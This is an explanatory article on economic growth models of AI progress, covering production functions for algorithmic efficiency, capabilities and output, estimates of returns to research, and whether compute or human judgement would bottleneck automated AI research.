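# Growth models of AI progress with separate production functions for algorithmic efficiency, capabilities and output

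## What the three production functions describe

Growth models of AI progress are sets of equations that economists use to work out how fast AI could improve and how that would affect the economy. One family of these models divides AI progress into three steps. Research makes algorithms more efficient. Efficient algorithms, combined with more computing power for training, produce more capable AI systems. Capable systems raise economic output. Capable AI can also do part of the research, and higher output pays for more computers, data and staff. Economists build these models mainly to find out whether this feedback loop could make AI progress speed up without more researchers or computers from outside it.

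Each step has its own production function, a rule that gives the amount of something produced from the amounts of its inputs. If a bakery makes 20 loaves per hour of work, its production function is 20 times the hours worked, so five hours give 100 loaves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI version most fully. In it, algorithmic efficiency ($A$) is the inverse of the training compute (the number of calculations performed in training) needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles $A$. Capabilities ($C$) are how well AI systems perform tasks. Output ($Y$) is economic value, which can be a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue.

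### What a single measure of progress hides

$A$, $C$ and $Y$ can't always be combined into one measure of AI progress, because they need not rise together. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. By that measure, $A$ grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But matching GPT-2 with less training doesn't raise $C$. To raise $C$, a lab has to use the savings to train a stronger model. If capabilities had a hard ceiling, $A$ could keep rising long after $C$ had stopped.

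Capabilities could also stall because the new algorithms only work at scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which $C$ equals the smaller of $A$ and $T$, multiplied by $T$, where $T$ is the compute used for training and $A$ is best read as the quality of the algorithms a lab has found. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the lab uses more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress so far has mostly produced gains at large scales, though labs may have found large-scale algorithms because they were scaling up.

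The link from capabilities to output is even looser. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson asked how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative. He chose not to measure this by GDP growth, because bottlenecks might hold GDP back for years while capabilities grew explosively. Early data are consistent with this concern. Models improved greatly over the three years before a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in that time.

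### Stocks, flows and elasticities

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like the water coming from the tap. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, is a stock, and research produces the flow that adds to it, which economists write as $\dot{A}$. If $A$ is 100 and research adds 50 in a year, $A$ is growing at 50% a year. Hiring twice as many researchers therefore makes $A$ grow faster rather than doubling it.

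An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If capabilities had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to training compute, 1% more compute would raise capabilities by about 0.5%, and doubling capabilities would take four times the compute. Elasticities have no units, so Cunningham and colleagues can multiply them along a chain of causes to calculate the strength of a whole feedback loop.

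On a balanced growth path, every variable grows at a constant rate. For example, research effort and $A$ might both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues treat the recent history of AI as roughly balanced growth, since algorithmic progress has been fairly steady. They do not expect this assumption to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, $A \times T$. In an example from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, one calculation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run a tenth of the size would do as well. This treats better algorithms and bigger computers as interchangeable, a strong assumption that fails when better algorithms only work at large scale. *GATE* (2025), which presents a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, still relies on effective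 compute. It argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well, but acknowledges that the measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

### Splitting work into tasks

Growth economists usually use a task model to work out how much AI helps a research team when it can do some of the team's work but not all of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) bases its task model on a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest.

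Applied to AI labour, it works like this. AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks. The human workforce, $L$, spreads itself evenly over the remaining share, $1-f$. AI labour, $N$, counted in units of human work, spreads itself over its own share. Multiply together the work done on all the tasks, giving each task a weight equal to its share of the total, and the result (apart from a constant) is

$$\text{effective labour} = L^{1-f} \times N^{f}.$$

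This is a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies its inputs together, each raised to a fixed exponent that is also its elasticity. If AI can do half the tasks and the number of human researchers stays fixed, 100 times more AI labour raises effective labour tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase multiplies effective labour by about 63. When AI can do every task ($f = 1$), human labour drops out of the formula and effective labour grows in proportion to AI labour.

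The Cobb–Douglas form optimistically assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people, however few tasks AI can do. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form doesn't require this. Its elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is exactly one, CES becomes Cobb–Douglas. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits effective labour, however much of the other is added. For the same team, with AI able to do half the tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times more AI workers almost doubles effective labour, and no number of them could more than double it.

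Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity of substitution below one is the natural case. If it were above one, accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode, even without automating any new tasks, and this has not happened. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also put the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than one, but they regard it as unsettled whether AI will raise it. Cunningham and colleagues do not choose a functional form for AI research. They think nobody understands well enough how human and AI researchers differ, and that the elasticity of research with respect to AI capabilities is enough for their purposes, if it can be measured.

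Another weakness of simple task models is that they treat the list of tasks as fixed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2016) model, people invent new tasks while machines take over old ones, so the automated share might never rise. For example, a research team whose AI does all of last year's tasks may have different tasks this year.

### Where each input enters

| Input | Function it enters | What it does |
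|---|---|---|
| Human research labour ($L$) | Research | Does AI research and engineering |
| Inference compute ($K$) | Research | Runs trained models, here as research workers |
| Experimental compute ($E$) | Research | Tests research ideas |
| Training compute ($T$) | Capabilities | Trains the model |
| Data ($D$) | Capabilities | Supplies the text, examples and training environments from which the model learns |

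The product of each function also feeds the others. The level of $A$ enters the capabilities function, and it enters the research function because past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier. Capabilities enter the research and output functions. AI labour, $N$, comes from running models of quality $C$ on inference compute $K$, so a lab can get more of it by buying chips or building better models. In models of the whole economy, output also depends on ordinary capital, on workers in every other industry and on general productivity ($Z$), which is how efficiently the economy uses them.

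Training, experiment and inference compute each have their own variable, although a lab could use the same chips for all three. Training and inference are separate because their costs behave differently. *GATE* likens a trained model to the product of ordinary research, because the lab pays for it once and can then copy it any number of times. The lab pays for inference at every use. Experiments have their own variable because they might hold up everything else. A lab with a million excellent AI researchers could still be stuck if it had few spare chips on which to test their ideas.

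Modellers disagree about whether to include data. Davidson's 2023 report and *GATE* leave it out, while Cunningham and colleagues include it on the grounds that a lack of good data could hold back capabilities even while algorithms improve.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Differing definitions confuse much of the public argument about AI improving itself. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the confusion in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and Whitfill gave up using it as a technical term.

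Under full automation of research, AI does all the work of improving AI. AI being able to do all of it is a weaker condition, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people in the job. Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that speeds up while all outside inputs stay fixed. Explosive growth is so fast that the model's variables reach infinity in finite time. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which does not guarantee explosive growth.

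Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of computers and AI does all the research. Each time $A$ doubles, the AI researchers get better, but they have also used up the easy ideas, so the flow of improvements rises by only 80%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 13 and 15 months, so progress slows down even though research is fully automated. Nobody knows whether real AI research would behave this way. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration. Trammell and Korinek, looking at the economy as a whole, also find that automating research might not transform growth unless machines take over ordinary production too.

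If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, each lasting 12 months divided by its place in the sequence, progress speeds up forever. The total time the doublings take still grows without limit, so $A$ is finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5), infinitely many fit into 24 months and $A$ reaches infinity. Aghion and colleagues call the first pattern a Type I growth explosion and the second a Type II growth explosion. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the second result is best read as a sign that growth would continue until it hit some limit that the equations leave out.

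Acceleration can also end if elasticities fall as some input becomes scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues consider such a fall likely. An explosion does not require full automation. Aghion and colleagues show that in the Cobb–Douglas case, output can reach infinity in finite time while people still do some of the tasks.

### Where the models came from

The mathematician I. J. Good did not distinguish between these ideas in 1965. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." But Good did not account for how hard each further improvement would be. In 1995, Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in general, in which new ideas can become harder to find as old ones accumulate. When they do, steady growth needs an ever-growing number of researchers. Aghion, Jones and Jones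 added machines to that equation in 2017. They split research into tasks to work out when AI would only raise the growth rate and when it would make growth explode. They found that a few essential tasks that only people can do might be enough to prevent the explosion.

Their equations treated AI as a kind of capital and did not include training runs. Davidson's 2023 report introduced effective compute, which grows through better software, better chips and more spending, and simulated how AI might speed up its own development. *GATE* combined a similar model with a model of the economy that determines how much is invested in AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for faster-than-exponential growth when progress in some fields of research speeds up progress in others and output funds more research.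 They call all such growth "explosive", which is a looser use of the word. Cunningham and colleagues built on that work later in 2026. They separated the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and listed figures that AI companies could publish to let outsiders measure the feedback.

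## How research raises algorithmic efficiency

Most models of AI research use Jones's 1995 equation. Applied to AI, it reads

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} \times A^{1-\beta}.$$

$\dot{A}$ is the improvement in algorithmic efficiency per unit of time. $R$ is research effort, an index that combines human researchers, AI labour and the compute for experiments. (There is also a constant in front, which only sets the units.)

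The exponent $\lambda$ is the elasticity of improvements with respect to effort at a given moment. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvement per month. It is probably lower, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a lab would have to quadruple its effort to double its pace.

The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the improvement into a growth rate, $g_A$:

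$$g_A = R^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, a team of fixed size can keep $A$ growing at the same rate forever. If $\beta$ is 1, every doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. For values in between, past discoveries increase the improvement the team makes each month, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant. With $\beta$ at 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in $A$ doubles the monthly improvement, but the growth rate halves because the stock is four times as large.

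### Returns to research

The long-run effect of research effort on $A$ depends on the ratio of the two exponents, $r = \lambda/\beta$, known as the returns to research. A lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises $A$ by $r$%.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define $r$ more intuitively as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The two definitions agree when $\lambda$ is 1. In one of their examples, the first three doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 research papers. Each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, so $r$ is about 0.63. If the doublings took 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, $r$ would be about 1.7. When $r$ is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before.

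Researchers can't observe $r$ directly, but on a balanced growth path it equals a ratio of two growth rates. To see why, take logarithms of the equation for $g_A$:

$$\ln g_A = \lambda \ln R - \beta \ln A.$$

The rate at which the logarithm of a quantity changes is the quantity's growth rate. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives

$$\text{growth rate of } g_A = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A.$$

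On a balanced growth path $g_A$ is constant, so the left side is zero. That leaves $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, and hence

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

These growth rates are logarithmic. Something that triples every year has a growth rate of $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and something that grows tenfold every year has a growth rate of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. If research effort and $A$ both triple every year, $r$ is 1. If $A$ instead grows tenfold, $r$ is 2.1.

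The formula is useful only if AI research is near such a path. Under the Jones equation, $A$ moves towards it. When $A$ grows too fast for the growth in effort, the right side of the differentiated equation is negative and $g_A$ falls. The adjustment is faster when effort grows faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that its half-life is a matter of months for AI, because compute is growing quickly. In the US economy, where research inputs grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, closing half the gap would take more than a decade even with $\lambda$ at 1.

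### Adding up research effort

The growth rate of research effort $R$ is the sum of each input's growth rate multiplied by the elasticity of $R$ with respect to that input. If a lab's staff doubles in a year while its experimental compute quadruples, for example, the growth in $R$ depends on the elasticities for staff and compute. There are no direct measurements of these elasticities, so Cunningham and colleagues use each input's share of spending instead, assuming that labs minimize the cost of their research.

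If the last dollar spent on chips brought more research than the last dollar spent on staff, a lab could get more research for the same money by moving dollars from staff to chips. A lab that minimises its costs has already made all such moves, so the last dollar brings the same amount of extra research, $m$, wherever it goes. For an input $x$ with price $p$, this means that

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = m \, p.$$

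Now multiply both sides by $x/R$. The left side becomes the elasticity of $R$ with respect to $x$. The right side becomes $m/R$, which is the same for every input, times the lab's spending on $x$. Elasticities are therefore proportional to spending. If doubling every input doubles $R$, the elasticities also add up to 1, so each one must equal its input's share of spending, $S$. (This last condition is harmless, since $R$ is only an index and $\lambda$ can absorb any other returns to scale.) The growth of research effort is then a spending-weighted average:

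$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K,$$

where $L$, $E$ and $K$ are again human labour, experimental compute and inference compute.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, apply a version whose only inputs are staff and compute to OpenAI. The company's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of R&D costs, raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settle on 67%. With that share, OpenAI's research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15 (just over 3 times a year), since its compute grew at 1.3 (3.7 times a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3 times a year).

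AI labs may not minimise their costs. If a lab can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price, it spends less on them than their usefulness would justify, so compute's share of its spending understates compute's elasticity. The share overstates the elasticity when a lab is stuck with a long contract for chips it can't use well. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending still reveals what a lab believes about the value of each input, but those beliefs can be wrong.

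The weights on the research inputs hardly matter for past data. OpenAI's staff and compute grew at similar rates, so $g_R$ had to lie between 0.85 and 1.3 whatever the true weights were. The weights matter far more when one input grows much faster than the others, as AI labour would if a lab could suddenly run a million AI researchers.

To measure the growth of research inputs without using each input's share, economists could subtract the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending. But no existing price index suits AI research, in which the price of compute falls rapidly and wages do not.

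### How fast algorithms have improved

The most widely used figure for $g_A$ is a tripling every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived it by comparing how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard test collections. The paper started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of data it learned from, and added terms that let each unit of size and data count for more every year. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

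Whitfill and colleagues measured capabilities using METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a person if an AI agent can complete it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share their algorithms. Within these families, 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

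At that rate, a time horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. Training compute accounts for a factor of about four, and the remaining factor of about 3.5 is the estimate of annual algorithmic progress. This includes some gains from post-training, the later phase in which labs teach a model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. The estimate depends on an elasticity from only two model families, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

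In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This figure covers the whole of training and is a judgement rather than the result of one calculation. Ho surveyed several estimates, including sixfold and 16-fold a year, and thought they all missed part of the gains from post-training. For example, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to do equally well on some science and mathematics tests.

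Part of the gap between 3 and 10 therefore arises because the estimates cover different stages of training. Better data may explain another part. Labs now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Some of these savings are partly an accounting effect, because they leave out the compute used to train the other models. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

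The estimates also have statistical problems. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that every lab had equally good software in any given year, which is false. According to Ho's 2026 essay, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make estimated growth up to nine times slower. Benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is, since labs may train models to do well on tests in ways that don't carry over to real work.

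The gains from algorithmic innovations also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed for very small runs by a factor of only about 8, far less than the usual estimates imply for large ones. They also found that the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer made up 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. A formula that assumes steady growth fits poorly when progress comes in a few large jumps.

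Even with good data on research effort, $r$ can't be estimated precisely when estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from 2 to 50 times a year. If effort tripled every year, that range would allow any value of $r$ from about 0.6 to 3.6.

### How fast research inputs have grown

The data on inputs are less contentious, though most are close proxies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading labs has grown by a factor of two to three each year since 2022 or 2023, but total staff includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Estimates for a single company also vary. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use a factor of 1.6 a year, while Ho and Whitfill use 2.3.

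The world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

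There are no public figures for how much compute labs use to run AI researchers. It was probably too little to matter before coding agents became useful, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If that inference is now a substantial research input, counting only staff and experiments understates how fast research effort is growing and makes estimates of $r$ too high.

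### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known estimates come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied several fields outside AI. They put $r$ at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, with general productivity ($Z$) in place of $A$, and at about 5 for computer chips. The returns to research evidently differ a great deal between fields, although critics have objected that the chip result depends heavily on how one measures research.

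Even the figure for the whole economy is uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones equation to the same data and got a similar value, 0.25. But research inputs and productivity had risen together so steadily that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart. The data could not rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity.

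Their best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the measure of research effort, and the saving in compute at a given playing strength as the measure of progress. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39, $\beta$ at 0.48 and $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This time the data did show that effort mattered. (The developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, however, which would distort the estimate.)

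Stockfish also shows how badly the ratio of growth rates can misestimate $r$. Efficiency grew at 55% a year and tests at 23%, which gives an $r$ of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. With $\lambda$ at 0.39 and effort growing that slowly, closing half the distance to a balanced growth path takes nearly eight years, and the data cover only 11. AI labs should approach balanced growth much sooner because their inputs grow much faster. But if $\lambda$ is similarly low in AI research, closing half the distance would still take about a year and a half, which is long for an industry that changes its methods often.

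For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field. They combined it with a count of people publishing on the subject and deliberately vague prior assumptions about $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of research | $r$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | General productivity, 1948–2014 | Investment in intellectual property divided by researchers' wages | 0.32 | Bloom and colleagues |
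| US economy | Same | Same | 0.25 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Stockfish chess engine | Compute for a given playing strength, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Training compute, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Training data needed, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | Erdil and colleagues |
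| Solvers for logic problems | Speed, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Speed, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | Training compute | OpenAI's staff and compute, 2022–2025 | 0.95 | Ho and Whitfill |

Eth and Davidson argue from these figures that $r$ for AI software is probably above 1. They give most weight to computer vision and add that preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. They acknowledge, however, that the vision figure describes the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to operate one.

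Ho and Whitfill measured research effort both ways. Using counts of papers, their central estimates of $r$ were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. Using OpenAI's staff and compute, they got 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.95. Changing the input measure was enough to move the central estimate from above 1 to below it.

Both measures leave out relevant research. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute misses the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs, so including it would lower $g_R$ and raise $r$. But academic ideas may be less useful to a lab if nobody has shown that they work in large models.

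Ho's higher figure for algorithmic progress would make a much bigger difference. Using 10 times a year instead of 3 in the same calculation raises $r$ from 0.95 to 2. But Ho also warns that the usual method counts gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which would make $r$ too high, and now thinks explosive progress from software alone is less likely than before. Progress may also have sped up when reasoning models arrived, in which case combining a recent $g_A$ with older growth in inputs would exaggerate $r$. The data for language models are therefore compatible with an $r$ somewhat below 1 or well above it.

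### Would AI researchers get the same returns?

All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues extend them to AI by assuming that every kind of research effort interacts with past discoveries in the same way. An extra unit of $R$ then has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a machine.

This is easier to believe about $\beta$ than about $\lambda$, because how hard the next idea is to find should depend mostly on which ideas people have already found. $\lambda$ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, which depends on who they are. Thousands of copies of one model might all try the same thing, or they might share results faster than any human team could. Since $r$ is proportional to $\lambda$, halving $\lambda$ would halve $r$.

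The equation would also have to hold far outside the conditions that produced the data. Jones wrote it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply a lab's research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Given enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of $A$ limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

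Historical data are also more informative about the effect of having more researchers than about the effect of having better ones. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to AI research, and a far more capable system might contribute more than any number of ordinary researchers. Ho and Whitfill think that accounting for this could raise or lower $r$.

Staff and compute grew together in the past, so $r$ measures the return to increasing both. If AI labour grew while experimental compute stayed fixed, labs would get only part of that return. They would get about a third of it, assuming a Cobb–Douglas function and Ho and Whitfill's spending shares.

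## Whether AI labour and compute can replace human researchers

The estimate that labs would get a third of the usual return from AI labour alone assumes that the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. If it is lower, extra AI researchers become less useful as their number grows, because they run short of another input. That input could be experimental compute, or human judgement if AI does some parts of research badly.

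Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is above one, and complements when it is below one. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff. If $\sigma$ is 2, a cost-minimising lab will use 2% more chips per person, so chips will take a larger share of its budget. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it will use only 0.5% more chips per person, and their share will fall. If the inputs are substitutes, a lab can keep raising research effort by adding only one of them.

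### Human judgement

In the task model, with AI doing a share $f$ of the tasks, the CES form of effective labour is

$$\text{effective labour} = \left[ f^{1/\sigma} N^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-f)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} \right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues work with the elasticity of effective labour to AI labour. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-f}{f}\right)^{1/\sigma} \left(\frac{N}{L}\right)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

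When $\sigma$ is one, the elasticity equals $f$, however much AI labour there is. When $\sigma$ is below one, the elasticity falls as AI labour per human rises. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the formula becomes $1/(1 + N/L)$. The elasticity is then 0.50 with one AI worker per human, 0.09 with ten, and 0.01 with a hundred. With a hundred, doubling the AI workforce would raise effective labour by about half a percent.

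Davidson and colleagues reply that the automated share of tasks would rise above half, because the advances that give a lab more AI labour should also let AI do more of the tasks. If AI can do about 91% of them by the time there are a hundred AI workers per human, the elasticity is still 0.50.

| AI labour per human | Elasticity if AI does half the tasks | Automated share that keeps the elasticity at 0.50 |
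|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% |

The outcome depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast AI labour grows. To hold the elasticity constant, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, $f/(1-f)$, has to grow at $1-\sigma$ times the growth rate of AI labour per human. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI labour per human requires a tenfold rise in that ratio. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, it requires a 40-fold rise, which would take the automated share from, for example, 50% to nearly 98%.

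If some tasks are never automated, no speed of automation is enough. The elasticity eventually falls towards zero, and effective labour approaches a ceiling of $L \times (1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, which can grow only as fast as the human workforce.

The ceiling may be very high, though. With 99% of tasks automated, it is 10,000 times what the same people could do alone if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only about 300 times if $\sigma$ is 0.2. Both figures assume that every researcher can move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. If the last 1% needs a rare kind of judgement, most researchers won't be much help with it.

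### Experimental compute

The same reasoning applies to research labour as a whole and the compute for experiments. A team with more thinking time could design better experiments, or learn from small ones what it would otherwise learn from large ones, which would make labour and compute substitutes. But they are complements if every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute.

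For a long time there was no estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who borrowed a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing, where it measures how readily capital replaces labour. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI labs, but if the figure held for them and compute had the 67% weight that Ho and Whitfill use, unlimited AI labour with a fixed stock of chips would raise research effort by a factor of only about 2.5.

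Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first worked out why the number matters so much. They assumed that AI can fully replace human researchers, and that staff and compute stay fixed while algorithms improve. Better algorithms then let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. The condition for explosive growth in $A$ depends on $\sigma$:

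| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Returns to research ($r$) above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | $r$ times labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find ($\beta$ below 0) |

With labour's share at a third, the middle condition requires $r$ above 3. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because if it held, a human team of fixed size could have set off an explosion without AI.

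To estimate $\sigma$, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. If labs minimise their costs, the amount of experimental compute per employee should follow

$$\ln\left(\frac{E}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Comparing the labs' choices with prices gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

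The second version counts experiments instead of calculations. As a lab's best models grow, so does the compute it needs to test an idea at a realistic scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced $E$ with $E/T$, the number of frontier-size training runs that a lab could do for research. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

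Whether compute appears able to replace researchers depends on whether its price is measured per unit of compute or per frontier-sized experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, labs spent a growing share on something that had become more expensive than staff had, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with staff.

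Neither estimate is reliable. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements, when they calculate compute prices differently. The second stays near or below zero in nearly all their checks.

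Adding training compute to the equation drastically changed the estimate of $\sigma$, which is evidence against the first version because the estimate should not have changed if that version were correct. On the other hand, a lab could avoid some of the bottleneck in the second version if it stopped increasing the size of its largest models. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the lab could run more experiments on the same chips.

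### What a good fit can't settle

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model AI progress over five decades with a Cobb–Douglas function in which the exponents are 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. A compute exponent of 0.2 would account for this fivefold difference in doubling time.

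If these exponents applied to AI labs, AI labour alone would bring 80% of the usual return to research, rather than a third. Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on the US research and development services industry rather than on AI progress. About 80% of value added in that industry went to employees, and they assigned the rest to compute. AI labs now spend most of their research budgets on compute, so a 20% share for compute is probably too low for them. Performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers and patents.

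A Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of one by definition. Its good fit to past data can't show whether labour could replace compute, because both were growing throughout.

### Bottlenecks in other kinds of research

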